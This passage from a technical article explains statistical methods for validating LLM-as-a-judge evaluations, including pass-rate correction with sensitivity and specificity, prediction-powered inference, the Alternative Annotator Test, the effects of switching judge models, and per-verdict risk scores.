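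The paper's early version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives an example with toxic comments. Choosing the judge by agreement with the majority label favoured Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions matched people's on 55% of the comments, while Mistral Small's would have matched on 84%. These figures assume that 30% of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the true figure were 10%, Claude would have been the right choice, and we can't tell from the original data which figure is correct. Asking raters directly whether they would also accept "toxic" would remove the need for this assumption.

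Raters in Porbeck and colleagues' study of failure explanations disagreed about brevity, so a "maybe" option would be useful for that criterion. It should rarely be necessary for completeness, because an explanation either names every rule that barred the family or leaves one out. Raters who disagree about completeness should check the rules again.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula can correct its pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend one that dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen developed it for medical screening tests. The explanations that a judge passes are the good ones it accepts plus the bad ones it misses:

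observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Most judges in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 or less. Suppose such a judge passes 85% of a system's explanations:

(0.85 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.21 ≈ 0.48

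Only about 48% of the explanations are good. The judge would pass 96% of those and 75% of the rest, or about 85% of all the explanations.

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/0.21, or almost five. If the judge had happened to pass 87% of the sample instead of 85%, the estimate would be 57%. Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity add to this. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance combines all three:

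variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/g] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n explanations, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on g good explanations, and c is the specificity measured on b bad ones. With 1,000 judged explanations and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 25 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 73%. Judging a million explanations would reduce the margin only to 23 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small labelled set. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting more labels of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. Here that means about 140 bad and 60 good explanations, which would reduce the margin only to 24 points.

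The correction is far more useful when the judge is more accurate. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the same number of labels would give a margin of about 6 points.

The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad explanations equally often and the denominator is zero. It can also give impossible answers. With a specificity of 0.25, the judge should pass at least 75% of any set of explanations, so an observed rate of 70% would produce a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable if sampling error has pushed the estimate slightly below zero, but a much lower estimate probably means the measured error rates don't apply to the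 new texts.

### Combining a few human labels with many scores

A developer with 200 labels may not need the judge to estimate the pass rate. If people mark a random sample of 200 explanations and pass 48%, the margin of error is about 7 points, much smaller than the 25 points from using the lenient judge with the correction.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. A version called PPI++ calculates

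estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all explanations − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose people pass 50% of the labelled sample, while the judge passes 88% of it and 85% of all the explanations. The sample was probably slightly better than average, so the estimate for all the explanations should be below 50%. With λ = 0.4, it is 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.88), or about 49%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge can't tell good explanations from bad ones, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of this kind with the corrected pass rate and finds them more precise.

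A poor judge still contributes very little. With unlimited scores from the lenient judge, 200 human labels would be worth about as much as 219 labels without a judge, compared with about 700 for the better judge above. The labelled explanations must be a random sample of the system's output, so the developer can't use the test set with extra bad cases unless the calculation adjusts for them.

### May the judge replace a human rater?

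Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compare how well the judge and that rater each agree with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both.
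3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for members of the public recruited online.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. If the judge beats at least half of the raters, it passes.

On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six models passed, though sometimes only with a special prompt. The results depended on the criterion. For news summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the article. A judge of explanations should therefore be tested separately on each criterion.

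Calderon and colleagues also tried adding four randomly chosen examples with human labels to the prompt. On the summaries, the examples raised the average share of raters that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0% to 77%, perhaps because they showed it how people use the scale. But on ratings of emotional support for young people, GPT-4o's share fell from 55% to 3%, so a developer has to test the judge again after adding examples.

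A judge can pass this test without recognising bad explanations. Suppose three experts all pass the same 90 of 100 explanations and fail the other 10. A program that passes everything agrees with them on 90, while each expert agrees with the other two on all 100. The test subtracts an allowance of 0.2 from the experts' 100%, so the program only needs to score significantly above 80%, and 90% is enough. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, and a test set in which half the explanations are bad would also reveal the problem.

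The opposite problem occurs when raters disagree a lot, because the comparison becomes so noisy that even a good judge will probably fail.

The original test requires the same raters to mark every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the cases.

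### When the judge or the writer changes

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better at a particular task. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on the misleading pairs in LLMBar from 46% to 62%, and also helped on ordinary chatbot answers. No other move to a larger or newer model was clearly an improvement after they allowed for the number of comparisons. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points between successive releases of MiniMax M2. On another data set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest.

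One judge can be stricter than another even if they are similarly accurate. For example, the newer release of Claude Sonnet marked the Brazilian essays much lower than the older one did. A developer who switches judges halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the explanations.

The program around the judge can affect the results too. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the program had counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the gain may have come from the judges producing readable verdicts later.

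When only the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the same labelled explanations, but a new writer requires new labels because a judge's error rates can depend on who wrote the text. In an example with biology questions from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

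The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers and 1.38 on Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

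### Which verdicts should a person check?

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's average performance, but a family that receives a bad explanation is affected by one verdict. In October 2026, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, proposed a way to estimate which verdicts of a panel of judges are most likely to be wrong. It needs no human labels and uses the probabilities that the judges give to each verdict. The risk is higher if

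- the panel's average probability is close to 50%,
- the judges are unsure, or one is confident of a verdict that the others' answers don't support, or
- the probabilities change when the order of the answers or the rubric changes.

A program compares each of these signals with its usual values on other items, expresses it as a percentile from 0 to 1, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − first) × (1 − second) × (1 − third)]^(1/3)

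For percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, the risk is about 0.79. This is a ranking score and does not mean that the verdict has a 79% chance of being wrong.

Ba and colleagues compared the majority verdicts with the correct or human-preferred answers on five data sets:

| Data set | Wrong verdicts overall | Wrong verdicts in the lower-risk half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
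| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% |

A simpler method gives much of this benefit. When the verdicts were ranked only by how close the panel's average probability was to 50%, an average of 17.4% of those in the lower-risk half were wrong, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

The full method can catch some mistakes that all the judges make. In one pair of chatbot answers, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected, but the risk score was still 0.97 because swapping the answers had changed the judges' probabilities by an unusually large amount.

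The risk estimate would probably miss a flaw that every judge confidently misses, regardless of order or rubric. If no judge detects that the refused family owns a house, all three signals could be low. A developer who sends only high-risk verdicts to people should therefore also have them check a random sample of the rest.
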